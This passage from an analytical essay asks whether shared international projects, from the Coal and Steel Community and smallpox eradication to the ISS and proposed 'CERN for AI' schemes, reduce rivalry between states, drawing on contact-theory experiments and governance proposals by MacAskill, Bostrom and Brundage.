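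None of the six founding members of the Coal and Steel Community has fought another since 1945, but there are many other possible explanations for that peace. When the Community began, West Germany had no army and hosted hundreds of thousands of foreign troops. All six countries feared the Soviet Union, relied on American protection and had elected governments. Britain stayed out of the Coal and Steel Community at the start and didn't join the Economic Community until 1973, yet it was in no more danger of war with West Germany than France was.

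American protection doesn't explain everything either. Greece and Turkey both joined NATO in 1952 and came close to war over Cyprus in 1974. They had no equivalent of the Coal and Steel Community, but they also had an unresolved territorial dispute, while France and West Germany had settled theirs by 1957, when the Saarland rejoined Germany. I would guess that the Community did more to maintain an existing peace than to create one.

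### Two summer camps

Psychologists, unlike historians, can create rivals and then give them a shared project. In 1954 Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys, all about 11 and strangers to each other, to a camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. They kept the boys in two separate groups for the first week, then held a tournament with prizes only for the winners. The groups, which called themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles, burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins.

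Sherif first tried bringing the boys together for meals and films, but they threw food at each other. He then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone. In one, the camp's water supply failed. In another, a truck that was supposed to fetch lunch wouldn't start, so both groups pulled it with the rope from their tug-of-war. The hostility faded over about a week. Just after the tournament, 6% of the friends the Rattlers named were Eagles, and by the end 36% were. The share of Rattlers among the friends the Eagles named rose from 8% to 23%. Most of the boys asked to go home on the same bus.

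Sherif's experiment offers only limited support for shared projects between rival states. He had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much of the boys' hostility would have faded anyway once the tournament was over. Their feud was also only days old, and nobody had died in it.

Sherif had tried a similar experiment the year before at Middle Grove, in New York State, and it failed. The psychologist Gina Perry used his archive to reconstruct it in *The Lost Boys* (2018). The boys had made friends before the researchers split them into two groups. When the staff tried to start a feud by secretly damaging the boys' belongings, the boys worked out that the adults were to blame and refused to fight each other. Sherif called the study off, and at Robbers Cave he kept the groups apart from the beginning.

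Perry objects that the adults created the hostility they later removed. If so, we can learn little from Robbers Cave about hostility that people bring with them. A more hopeful reading of Middle Grove is that friendships formed beforehand can survive an attempt to provoke a quarrel. Rivals might then do better to start a shared project while they are still on speaking terms, though one abandoned experiment is weak evidence for that.

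### Does contact reduce prejudice?

In the same year as Robbers Cave, the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice under four conditions: the groups have equal status, they share a goal, they cooperate to reach it, and the authorities approve. A well-designed shared project would meet all four.

*A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies covering about 250,000 people in 38 countries. In 94% of the samples, people with more contact were less prejudiced. The average correlation was about −0.21, so differences in contact were associated with 4–5% of the variation in prejudice. Pettigrew and Tropp also reported that the benefit usually extended beyond the people someone had met to the whole group those people belonged to, which the relations claim depends on.

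Most of this evidence can't show that contact was the cause. Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, point out that only 5% of the studies were experiments, while 71% were surveys of people who had largely chosen whom they spent time with. Someone who already likes immigrants is more likely to have immigrant friends.

Paluck and her colleagues therefore looked only at experiments that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day after it began. They found 27, of which 24 had positive results. The average effect was still large, at 0.39 standard deviations. But it was 0.25 for prejudice about race, ethnicity, religion or immigration, and only 0.016 in the three studies whose researchers had published their analysis plans in advance. Larger studies also found smaller effects, which suggests that small studies with disappointing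 results may have gone unpublished. None of the experiments on racial or ethnic prejudice included anyone over 25, so they didn't test people of the age that usually commands armies.

### Football in Iraq and cricket in India

Two later trials tested whether goodwill spreads beyond the team. In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (2020), Mousa worked with Christian amateur footballers whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes in 2014. Many Christians believed that their Muslim neighbours had helped the attackers. Mousa added three players to each team for a two-month league and chose at random whether a team's newcomers would be Muslims or fellow Christians. The Muslim players had also fled the Islamic State, which probably made them easier to like.

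| What Mousa measured among the Christian players | Effect of having Muslim teammates |
|---|---|
| Willing to join a mixed team next season | Up 13 percentage points |
| Voted for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize | Up 26 points |
| Trained with Muslims six months later | Up 49 points |
| Used an $8 voucher at a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul | No detectable change |
| Went to a mixed dinner with families and friends | No detectable change |
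| Felt comfortable with Muslim neighbours | No detectable change |

The new friendships lasted at least six months, and 15% of the mixed teams recruited more Muslim players. But the players treated Muslims outside football much as before. Mousa suggests that effort, rather than hostility, may explain the difference, since voting was easy and visiting Mosul meant a 40-minute drive. The players with Muslim teammates became more likely to call Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions arbitrary, but they blamed Muslim civilians for Christian suffering as much as the other players did.

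Players on mixed teams that reached the final were an exception, as they also became more tolerant of Muslim strangers. Mousa had not planned that comparison and few teams reach a final, so the result may be due to chance. If it holds up, it connects the two claims about shared projects, because a vaccine that works would improve relations more than one that fails.

The economist Matt Lowe ran cricket leagues in Indian villages and randomly assigned men to play with or against men from other castes. His later review, *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025), describes the results. Men whose teammates all came from other castes picked about 50% more players from other castes for a future match. They also traded and made friends with men from other castes who had not been on their team, although this effect was weaker and Lowe had no evidence that it went beyond the village. Playing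 against other castes seemed to make relations slightly worse, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure.

Lowe also paid some teams for their joint results and others for each player's individual results. Collaboration helped about equally in both cases, so partners in a shared project may be able to compete for contracts or credit without losing goodwill, as long as they still want the same result.

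### What 41 experiments add

Lowe's review combines 41 experiments with 39,623 participants in 23 countries. All the researchers had registered their main measures in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favourable results. The average effect of contact was 0.08 standard deviations, about a fifth of what Pettigrew and Tropp had found. An effect of that size would, for example, raise the share of people who would welcome a neighbour from the other group from 50% to 54%. Lowe expects about one in four future programmes to make matters worse.

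More intensive contact didn't reliably help. Norwegian soldiers who shared a room with ethnic minorities during eight weeks of boot camp had a higher opinion of immigrants' work ethic afterwards, but were no more likely to think that immigrants made Norway a better place to live. In a similar trial, men who lived with female recruits became more egalitarian, but the change had vanished six months later. In both trials the recruits worked toward a common goal under an authority that insisted on cooperation, as Allport recommended.

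At a factory in West Bengal, the economist Arkadev Ghosh assigned Hindu workers to all-Hindu teams or to teams that included Muslims. On tasks that needed little coordination, mixing didn't reduce output but did little to improve attitudes. On assembly-line tasks, where each worker depended on the next, mixed teams produced less, but the Hindus' attitudes to Muslims improved.

If countries are like factory workers, a project that is easy to divide, like the Human Genome Project, may finish on time but do little for relations. A project like ITER, where engineers have to agree on measurements to the millimetre, may do more. Evidence from one factory can't establish this, but it is a reason to doubt that a single design will both keep a project on schedule and improve relations.

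Contact within a group can also affect how its members treat outsiders. In northern Nigeria, the political scientists Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren placed young Christian and Muslim men in 16-week computer classes. Mixed classes didn't reduce prejudice. Men in them discriminated less than men in single-religion classes, but mainly because the single-religion classes had increased discrimination. By analogy, a group of allies that builds a project without its rival could make its members more hostile to that rival, though findings from a classroom may not apply to alliances.

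### Smallpox, the cure and the weapon

The campaign to eradicate smallpox succeeded while its two strongest backers, the United States and the Soviet Union, were enemies. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed it to the WHO's assembly in 1958. An intensified campaign began in 1967, when the disease still killed about two million people a year. An American, D. A. Henderson, led it. The Soviet Union donated more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine, and the United States supplied money and specialists. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the assembly declared the world free of smallpox in 1980.

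The smallpox campaign cost about $300 million from 1967, and the countries that still had the disease paid roughly two-thirds. Smallpox was an easier target than malaria or polio. It infected only humans, nearly every case was visible, and one dose of a vaccine that survived tropical heat protected people for years. Health workers could find each outbreak and vaccinate everyone around it.

Smallpox eradication is the best example of rivals delivering a project together, but it is close to the worst example of cooperation making them less hostile, because the Soviet Union was preparing smallpox as a weapon throughout. In 1971 the disease infected ten people and killed three in Aralsk, a port in Soviet Kazakhstan, probably after an open-air weapons test on a nearby island. The Soviet government did not report the outbreak to the WHO. It signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and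 then expanded its programme. Ken Alibek, a senior official in that programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said the military kept tonnes of smallpox ready for use. He also said its preferred strain came from India, where Soviet doctors had collected it in 1967 while helping with eradication.

The doctors almost certainly didn't know what the army would do with their samples, and many of them worked well with Americans for years. But their goodwill didn't influence the officials who ran the weapons programme. Eradicating the disease also made the weapon more dangerous, because countries then stopped vaccinating.

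Health campaigns have briefly halted fighting. During El Salvador's civil war, the government and the guerrillas agreed to truces of a few days each year from 1985 so that health workers could vaccinate children. The war went on until 1992.

### Handshakes in orbit

In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz, and the crews visited each other's ships over two days. President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had agreed to the mission in 1972, when Cold War tensions had eased. American and Soviet engineers who had recently competed to reach the Moon had to design a common docking system and explain their safety procedures to each other.

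The two commanders, Thomas Stafford and Alexei Leonov, stayed friends until Leonov died in 2019, and Stafford spoke at his funeral. Relations between their governments worsened: plans for a second joint mission faded in the late 1970s, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and in 1982 the United States let the space agreement lapse in protest at martial law in Poland. This looks much like Mousa's football league, where the bond between teammates lasted but hardly anyone else changed.

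The International Space Station required much more cooperation. The United States brought Russia into the project in 1993, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from taking jobs in countries such as Iran. Crews have lived on the Station since November 2000. Neither side can easily run it alone, because Russian engines raise its orbit and American solar panels supply much of its electricity. From 2011 to 2020 American astronauts could reach it only on Russian rockets.

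Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Within days of the invasion, the head of its space agency suggested that without Russian engines the Station might fall on the United States or Europe. That July, three cosmonauts on board posed with the flags of Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine, and NASA publicly rebuked them. The same month, the two agencies signed a deal to keep carrying each other's crew members.

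| Project | What the partners needed from Russia | What happened after February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | Engines and fuel to hold its orbit | Mixed crews kept flying, and in 2023 Russia agreed to stay until 2028 |
| ITER | Magnets and other components | Russia kept its membership and delivered a nine-metre magnet in early 2023 |
| CERN | Researchers, some equipment and some money | CERN let its agreement with Russia expire in November 2024, which affected about 500 scientists |
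| ExoMars, a European rover | A rocket and a landing platform | Europe ended the partnership and put off the launch from 2022 to at least 2028 |

Mutual need explains the outcomes in the first three rows. Russia had never been a full member of CERN, and the laboratory could carry on without it. The break was still incomplete, because CERN kept its agreement with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow, and let Russians employed by institutions elsewhere continue. ExoMars doesn't fit this explanation, since Europe badly needed the Russian rocket and gave it up anyway. But Europe could store the rover for six years, which isn't possible with a space station that has people on board.

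Dependence can keep a project going through a war, but nothing here suggests that it prevents war. Russia attacked Ukraine, which isn't a partner on the Station, and the Station's partners haven't fought each other. But they had also avoided fighting each other for decades before the Station existed, and nuclear weapons are the more likely reason.

### Do states that join the same organisations fight less?

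Individual cases can mislead, so political scientists have compared thousands of pairs of states. Russett, Oneal and Davis reported in 1998 that between 1950 and 1985, pairs that belonged to more of the same international organisations were less likely to threaten or use force against each other. The researchers controlled for other influences, including democracy, trade, alliances and distance.

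The difficulty is that friendly states join more organisations together. Imagine 800 friendly pairs of states and 200 hostile pairs. Half of the friendly pairs share a project, but only a tenth of the hostile pairs do. Over ten years, 1% of the friendly pairs and 10% of the hostile pairs fight, whether or not they share a project.

| | Friendly pairs | Hostile pairs | Pairs that fight | Share that fight |
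|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share a project | 400 | 20 | 6 | 1.4% |
| Don't share a project | 400 | 180 | 22 | 3.8% |

The partners fight little more than a third as often, although in this example the projects have no effect at all. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing friendly pairs only with other friendly pairs, but they have to measure friendliness from outside, through trade or alliances. Governments know more about each other's intentions than these measures show, and they use that knowledge when choosing partners. Paluck and her colleagues found the same flaw in surveys of contact, and nobody can remove it here by assigning states to projects at random.

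Selection can also make joint projects look less helpful than they are. The United States helped set up the reactor project in North Korea because it feared a war there. In a study that included many projects of that kind, partners would often fight, and a real benefit might not show up.

Later studies found that the link to peace depends on the type of organisation. Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom argued in 2004 that counting memberships treats very different bodies as equivalent. They found that peace was linked mainly to organisations with strong institutions and a security mandate. A body that coordinates wheat research would not be expected to stop an invasion. Among regional trade organisations, Bearce and Omori (2005) found the clearest link to peace in those where national leaders met regularly. Selection may explain part of that too, since leaders on bad terms tend to avoid summits.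 But the finding fits the experiments, in which contact mostly changed how people treated those they had met.

### Who has to change their mind?

Suppose a shared project affected a national leader as much as contact affects the average participant in Lowe's review, raising the leader's confidence that the rival will cooperate from 50% to 54%. This leader would still race, because cooperating under the first table of payoffs requires two-thirds confidence. The same increase would change the decision only of a leader who was already close to that threshold, at about 63% or more. The comparison is loose, because prejudice differs from trust between governments, but it gives an idea of how much a small effect can change.

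Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet fusion physicist, had worked with Western colleagues for years and helped to put the idea for ITER before the 1985 summit. He also advised Mikhail Gorbachev, and few people who work on a shared project have that kind of access to a leader. In 1986 he and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged for American scientists to place earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The Soviet government had long resisted inspections on its own soil, and the visit helped to show that it might now accept them.

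Velikhov's contacts gave him colleagues he could trust and a practical proposal to take to his government. But Gorbachev already wanted better relations, and under an earlier Soviet leader the same friendships would probably have achieved little. To repeat Velikhov's success, a project would need its senior scientists to have regular access to their countries' leaders, and would have to rebuild that access each time a government changed.

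## Should the shared project be to build advanced AI itself?

In the projects discussed so far, AI was a tool for some other goal, such as ending a disease. Some researchers and politicians want countries to build the AI itself together, and many of them call this a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory. Most of these proposals are meant for the period before superintelligence is cheap enough for every country to buy its own.

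### Four projects with one name

The phrase "CERN for AI" has been part of the European debate since 2018, when a network of AI laboratories adopted it, according to CLAIRE's *CERN for AI*. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, catalogued 14 proposals and three existing projects that use the label, and concluded that people mean completely different things by it. There are at least four versions of the idea.

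The most ambitious version would merge the leading laboratories. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wants companies and countries to pool their most advanced work in one civilian project. He points out that today the best security engineer and the best safety researcher can each help only one company, which may not be the one with the most capable AI. A merged project would also be far ahead of everyone else, so it could slow down for safety without fearing that a rival would overtake it.

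Under Brundage's "5-4-5 plan", the partners would first secure their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to the highest of five security levels. Next they would learn how to keep very capable AI safe, reaching the highest of four safety levels. They would build AI far beyond human intelligence, the highest of five capability levels, only after both steps, and would then distribute smaller versions around the world. If they pooled their knowledge of how to build powerful AI before securing it, thieves could take everything at once. Brundage would start with a small coalition and let it grow. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports a stricter plan called MAGIC, which combines a single laboratory with a ban on training large models anywhere else.

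A second version would leave the companies alone and set up a new public laboratory to compete with them. The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI*, published in January 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It puts the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. Programme directors would pay outside teams to pursue risky ideas, as the American research agency ARPA does, while permanent staff would do the work that needs secrecy. The first members would be the EU and its close partners in Europe, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

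Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has instead said that the world would eventually need a "CERN for AGI", an international centre to coordinate safety research. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual job a person can. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar "AI Safety Project" that would bring together leading researchers and engineers. Duncan Snidal, whose work on relative gains came up earlier, was a co-author. AI companies would carry on as before, but they would have to let the centre study their models.

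The fourth version would give scientists shared access to AI. The number theorist Dimitris Koukoulopoulos (2026) proposed it in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, posted on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog in September 2026 after the dispute over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result. He wants governments to fund frontier AI for researchers, with free basic use for everyone and more computing power for those who apply. He argues that scientists can't safely give private companies confidential data or unpublished ideas, that companies care more about speed than about understanding, and that their best models are open only to a chosen few.

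Koukoulopoulos mentions Julia Stadlmann, who spent two years improving a record about gaps between prime numbers that had stood for more than a decade. AI-assisted teams beat her result within days. If the AI had been public, other researchers could still have used it to overtake her, but she could at least have used it too.

He suggests that the EU and Canada start together. The EU's scientific advisers had proposed a "CERN for AI in Science" in March 2024, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large scale initiative on artificial intelligence*. The United States has its own programme, the Genesis Mission.

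### An Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill has worked out the merger version in the most detail, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the American-led satellite organisation founded in 1964. He thinks many of the specifics are wrong, but hopes a concrete plan will be easier to criticise and will be ready if a crisis makes governments want one.

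The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. That would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts in return for a lead long enough for the project to pause when necessary.

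Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations outside the project, unless the project approved the run and could check that the model wouldn't be able to automate AI research. Other countries that kept to the same limit would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the profits. Countries that broke the limit would lose all trade in AI.

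Together those countries would own 10% of the project. Half of that share would be divided equally among them and half in proportion to population. If 190 countries qualified, one with 1% of their combined population would own about 0.08% of the project. If the project made $1 trillion a year in profit, that country would receive about $760 million a year, which is a lot for a poor country but probably not enough to stop a great power from building its own AI.

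Votes would be proportional to ownership. The United States would hold 52%, the other founders would hold 15% between them, and later members could buy 23%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds. The founders together would hold 67%, which is barely enough, so if one of them refused, the rest would need support from outside the group.

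But companies can buy shares too, and their shares carry no votes. If only voting shares count towards the total, the American percentage of the vote rises. MacAskill also doesn't say whether the 10% for countries in good standing would carry votes.

| Shares without votes | American share of the votes | Enough alone for major decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | No |
| The 10% for countries in good standing | 58% | No |
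| The 23% for later members, if companies buy all of it | 68% | Yes |
| Both | 78% | Yes |

In his summary of the plan, MacAskill says that two-thirds of the founders must also agree to a major decision. With nine founders, the United States would need at least five others to agree. His draft treaty omits this rule, although without it the other two-thirds requirement might not limit the United States at all.

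MacAskill also wants physical safeguards. Half of the project's chips would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, with kill switches that all the founders' leaders could reach. The weights would be encrypted, and at least two-thirds of the founders would have to act together to unlock them. Mathematicians already know how to share a decryption key this way. With nine founders, for example, they would hide the key in a curve that any six points determine but five do not, and give each founder one point.

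MacAskill proposes encrypting the weights only if it proves technically feasible. Even then, once the founders unlock the weights to run the model, whoever controls the building that houses the chips might copy them. If one founder could use the kill switches alone, New Zealand could stop the whole project. If several had to agree, the United States might need only a few allies among them to keep it running.

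### Buying shares in the winner

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes a model in which private companies keep building AGI under their own government's rules, but people and governments everywhere can buy shares in them. This would not require a new international organisation. He describes the model as close to what already happens, and thinks that laws protecting property are more reliable than an untested institution.

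In Bostrom's main example, a single "AGI Corp" is based in the United States and sells shares worldwide, even to rival powers, perhaps capped at 20% for any one country. The American government could still block dangerous products, but would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could also place data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its promise. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company is better than several.

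Shares would give a rival something to lose. Suppose AGI Corp creates gains of 100, and that both shares and sabotage are free. By Grieco's formula for relative gains, a rival that owns nothing has a utility of −100*k*, where *k* is how much it minds Americans gaining more than it does. If it owns 20% and Americans own the rest, its utility is 20 − 60*k*, which is better at any *k*. A rival with no shares would gain from sabotaging the company if it minded the gap at all, while one with 20% would gain only if *k* was above one-third. Shares therefore help, but may not be enough for a rival that thinks mainly about military power.

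Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than a national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, shared AGI equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He puts the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly lower but still very unequal. Taxes on the profits would help poor people only in countries that collect them.

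Fewer people could control AGI Corp than own it. Bostrom suggests classes of shares with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share. If 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one each, the owners of that 1% would hold 91% of the votes. He gives these numbers only as an illustration, and would prefer to spread votes widely as well as ownership.

Owning shares also doesn't guarantee access to the AI. The National's *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its most advanced models, which alarmed European governments. A foreign shareholder might still have received dividends but would have lost the use of the models. Bostrom had foreseen such restrictions.

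### Which objections apply to which version?

Critics often attack "CERN for AI" as if it were one plan, but most objections apply strongly only to some versions.

| Objection | Merger | New public laboratory | Safety centre | Shared access | Shares in companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It would start far behind | No | Strongly | Only if companies withhold models | Partly | No |
| Governments and companies won't agree to it | Strongly | Partly, because of the cost | Slightly | Slightly | Partly |
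| It would concentrate power | Strongly | Slightly | No | No | Strongly, if there is one company |
| Secrets would leak | Strongly | Once it has some worth stealing | Partly | Slightly | About as much as now |
| Limits and inspectors should come first | Slightly, if it includes a ban | Strongly | Partly | Strongly | Strongly |

### Could a public laboratory catch up?

Europe has used the label "CERN for AI" for official policy. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a CERN-like institution for AI in July 2024, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (2024). In February 2025 she announced €20 billion of EU money as part of a €200 billion investment plan. In Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025), Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations called the amount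 very promising but asked where the new facilities would be and who would run them.

The Commission has mostly paid for computers and research grants. By November 2026 the EU had 19 "AI factories", which are computing centres for researchers and small firms. Seven much larger "gigafactories" are due to follow (ABC Color, *Von der Leyen recibe una hoja de ruta para impulsar la IA*, 2026). The Commission opened the call for them at the end of July (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). It is offering up to €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract at least €20 billion more.

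The EU also held a competition to build a frontier model. A group led by the Italian company Domyn won with a plan for an open model of more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official languages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. Nineteen member states have also designed a joint AI investment project, according to Income Magazine's *Comisia Europeană salută elaborarea primului proiect important de interes european comun*. Eleven of them will subsidise the direct participants, much as the funders of the Human Genome Project each paid their own laboratories.

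Hoos and Irgens argue in *The European Commission is playing with words* that none of this is a CERN for AI. They lead the board of the network that adopted the phrase in 2018. They say CERN has a treaty, long-term public funding, independence from industry and the Commission, and one main site where scientists from many countries work before taking what they learned home. The gigafactories will be in several places and rely on private investors. Hoos and Irgens are right about the difference, but a treaty alone wouldn't give an AI project the head start that CERN had when it built its latest collider.

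Funding is the more serious problem. The €30 billion for the gigafactories is about what the Centre for Future Generations wanted for its laboratory. Five American companies expected to invest $450 billion in AI in 2026 alone, almost 13 times as much. According to TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor*, the United States produced 59 notable AI models last year, China produced 35, and Europe, including Britain, produced two.

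The think tank replies that money isn't everything. It points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built a strong model with relatively few resources, and argues that new training methods gave latecomers an opening. That argument was reasonable in January 2025, but the leading companies can run the same methods on far more chips, and they now use their own models to speed up their research. In July 2026 an EU expert forum concluded that the next one to two years would probably decide whether Europe could still act (Agenda Digitale, *Frontier AI in UE, la strada per la sovranità*, 2026). An EU envoy gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). A new laboratory could spend most of that time hiring staff and waiting for its building.

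How much this matters depends on what the laboratory is for. Since older AI becomes cheap quickly, a public laboratory that stays a year behind could still give scientists a useful and trustworthy model. Koukoulopoulos's proposal would therefore still work with a modest gap, although it wouldn't resolve his complaint about companies' unreleased models. But a laboratory meant to steer the most dangerous AI would have to be at the frontier.

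The real CERN has chosen a smaller project. On 15 October 2026 it signed a statement of intent with Mistral, a French AI company, to develop AI models for science. The first, called Flare, will learn from billions of simulated particle collisions and should replace some of the specialised programs that physicists use to identify particles. CERN has a clear use for it, because it expects its collider to produce ten times as many collisions after an upgrade around 2030. Marchandon reported for Reuters that CERN said the partnership's AI should serve all physicists. The partners gave no budget or timetable, and Inc. Russia adds that the statement commits neither of them to carrying out or funding the project. Flare most resembles a shared-access project and has little to do with building superintelligence.

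### Would the leaders give up their lead?

A merger avoids the problem of catching up but requires the leading countries and companies to share. Britain refused to share its fusion work in 1958, and the United States shared its satellites in 1964 on terms that gave it most of the votes.

MacAskill thinks the United States could accept similar terms for AGI. Its partners would share the cost, which matters if the largest training run costs $1 trillion by the end of the decade, as he expects from present trends. They would also supply skilled people and give the project priority for chips. If the United States refused, they could threaten to withhold the machines that the Dutch company ASML builds for making advanced chips.

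Europe could make no such threat in 1964, so the founders in MacAskill's proposal would bargain from a stronger position than Intelsat's did. But carrying out the threat would hurt ASML, which also makes a crucial part of its best machines in California. MacAskill answers that the threats needn't be very credible because the United States would give up so little. That may be true, but its partners would then gain little control.

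He also expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close and could leave them powerless. So far this pressure has pushed governments both toward and away from cooperation. The American restrictions in June gave allies a stronger reason to want a share of control, but also showed that Washington was willing to cut them off. China proposed export controls on model weights in October, according to TRT Haber.

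Brundage thinks his version lacks support mainly because there is no detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and countries. Better plans would help, but a company that expects to win the race may not like any plan that ends it.

### One project, one centre of power

If a merger succeeded, whoever controlled the project might control the most powerful technology in the world. MacAskill considers this one of the main risks of his proposal compared with well-regulated private companies. But he argues that a coalition is less likely than a single country to become a dictatorship, because each member will demand protection from the others. He also wants the AI to be loyal to no single country or person.

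These protections have to hold after the project succeeds, when breaking them would be most tempting. A government with half the chips on its territory and a copy of the weights could ignore the vote. Bostrom's model has the same commitment problem, since a promise not to nationalise AGI Corp depends on the courts that enforce it. He would make the promise harder to break by giving powerful people and foreign governments a financial interest in the company. This might deter a government that still needs investors, but less so once its AI can replace them.

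### More partners, more leaks

Bostrom doubts that a project with staff from nearly 200 countries could keep its secrets. Suppose each country has a 2% chance of leaking the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year would be 17% with nine founding countries and 98% with 190.

But separate companies can leak too. If five companies each have a 5% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 23%, which is higher than for the nine founders. These figures are invented, but they show why Brundage puts security first. A merger among a few countries could reduce leaks if it made each site much safer. He would also divide up the secrets, so that someone who understood one part of the training process couldn't reveal the rest. He admits that too much secrecy inside the project could make outsiders stop trusting it.

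### Should limits and inspectors come first?

Some critics think the attention to joint laboratories is a distraction. They argue that a lack of enforcement and political will holds safety back more than a lack of research does. They want countries to agree first on "red lines", things that no developer may do, and then create inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They think a CERN for AI would realistically be another laboratory trying to catch up, which would do little for safety. Merging all developers into one project and halting outside work would help, but they don't expect it to happen.

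The critics' point about enforcement is strong, because a company in a hurry could ignore whatever a joint centre discovered about making AI safe. Rivals could also agree on limits without working in the same building or sharing designs. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). A week earlier, von der Leyen had invited the leading AI companies to talks and asked for international work on testing (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). No merger of laboratories has comparable support, though a call for testing doesn't commit anyone to it.

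The historical argument for this order is weaker. The critics say countries usually agree on rules before they build the institution. That fits the ozone treaties, which began with a general agreement in 1985 and added firm limits two years later. But governments founded the IAEA in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which relies on the agency's inspectors, opened for signature only in 1968. The agency was also meant from the beginning to help countries use nuclear energy peacefully.

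Inspection has drawbacks too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would build up in stages. It acknowledges that countries would miss out on some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspectors might leak sensitive information. So the objection about secrets also applies to the treaty, although inspectors may need to see much less than partners who build a model together.

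Kevin Frazier prefers the opposite order in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*. Some research probably does have to come early, because inspectors need to know what to look for. Suppose countries ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations, and better methods make training three times more efficient every year. Two years later, a developer could legally build an equally capable model with about 10²⁶ operations. Somebody would have to notice this and lower the limit, or find a way to test models directly for dangerous abilities. A joint safety centre could do that work for the inspectors, and it could start small, before any country had agreed to share a frontier model.

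## Does sharing a powerful technology also spread its dangers?

A joint AI project needs inspectors because its members could misuse what they share. Nuclear energy has the longest record of this problem. It is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and hostile uses. A reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium, which can be used in a bomb.

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons. A committee led by two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, looked for a way to prevent an arms race. It concluded that nuclear power and nuclear bombs required the same industry, so inspectors would struggle to tell a peaceful uranium plant from a military one. The committee therefore wanted an international body to do the dangerous work itself. Any government that ran its own uranium plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it claimed the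 plant was for.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this idea to the United Nations that June. His International Atomic Development Authority would have owned or managed all the dangerous steps, including mining uranium and enriching it for reactors or bombs, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). It would have licensed and inspected everything else. Baruch also wanted penalties for violations that no country could veto, a subject Acheson and Lilienthal had deliberately avoided, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains.

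The two powers disagreed about who should go first. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, because it was bringing its troops home from Europe while Soviet troops remained. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned first, objecting that the plan would stop its nuclear programme while leaving the Americans far ahead until everyone had settled the details (Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of the Cold War*). This was a commitment problem, since whichever side moved first had to trust the other to follow.

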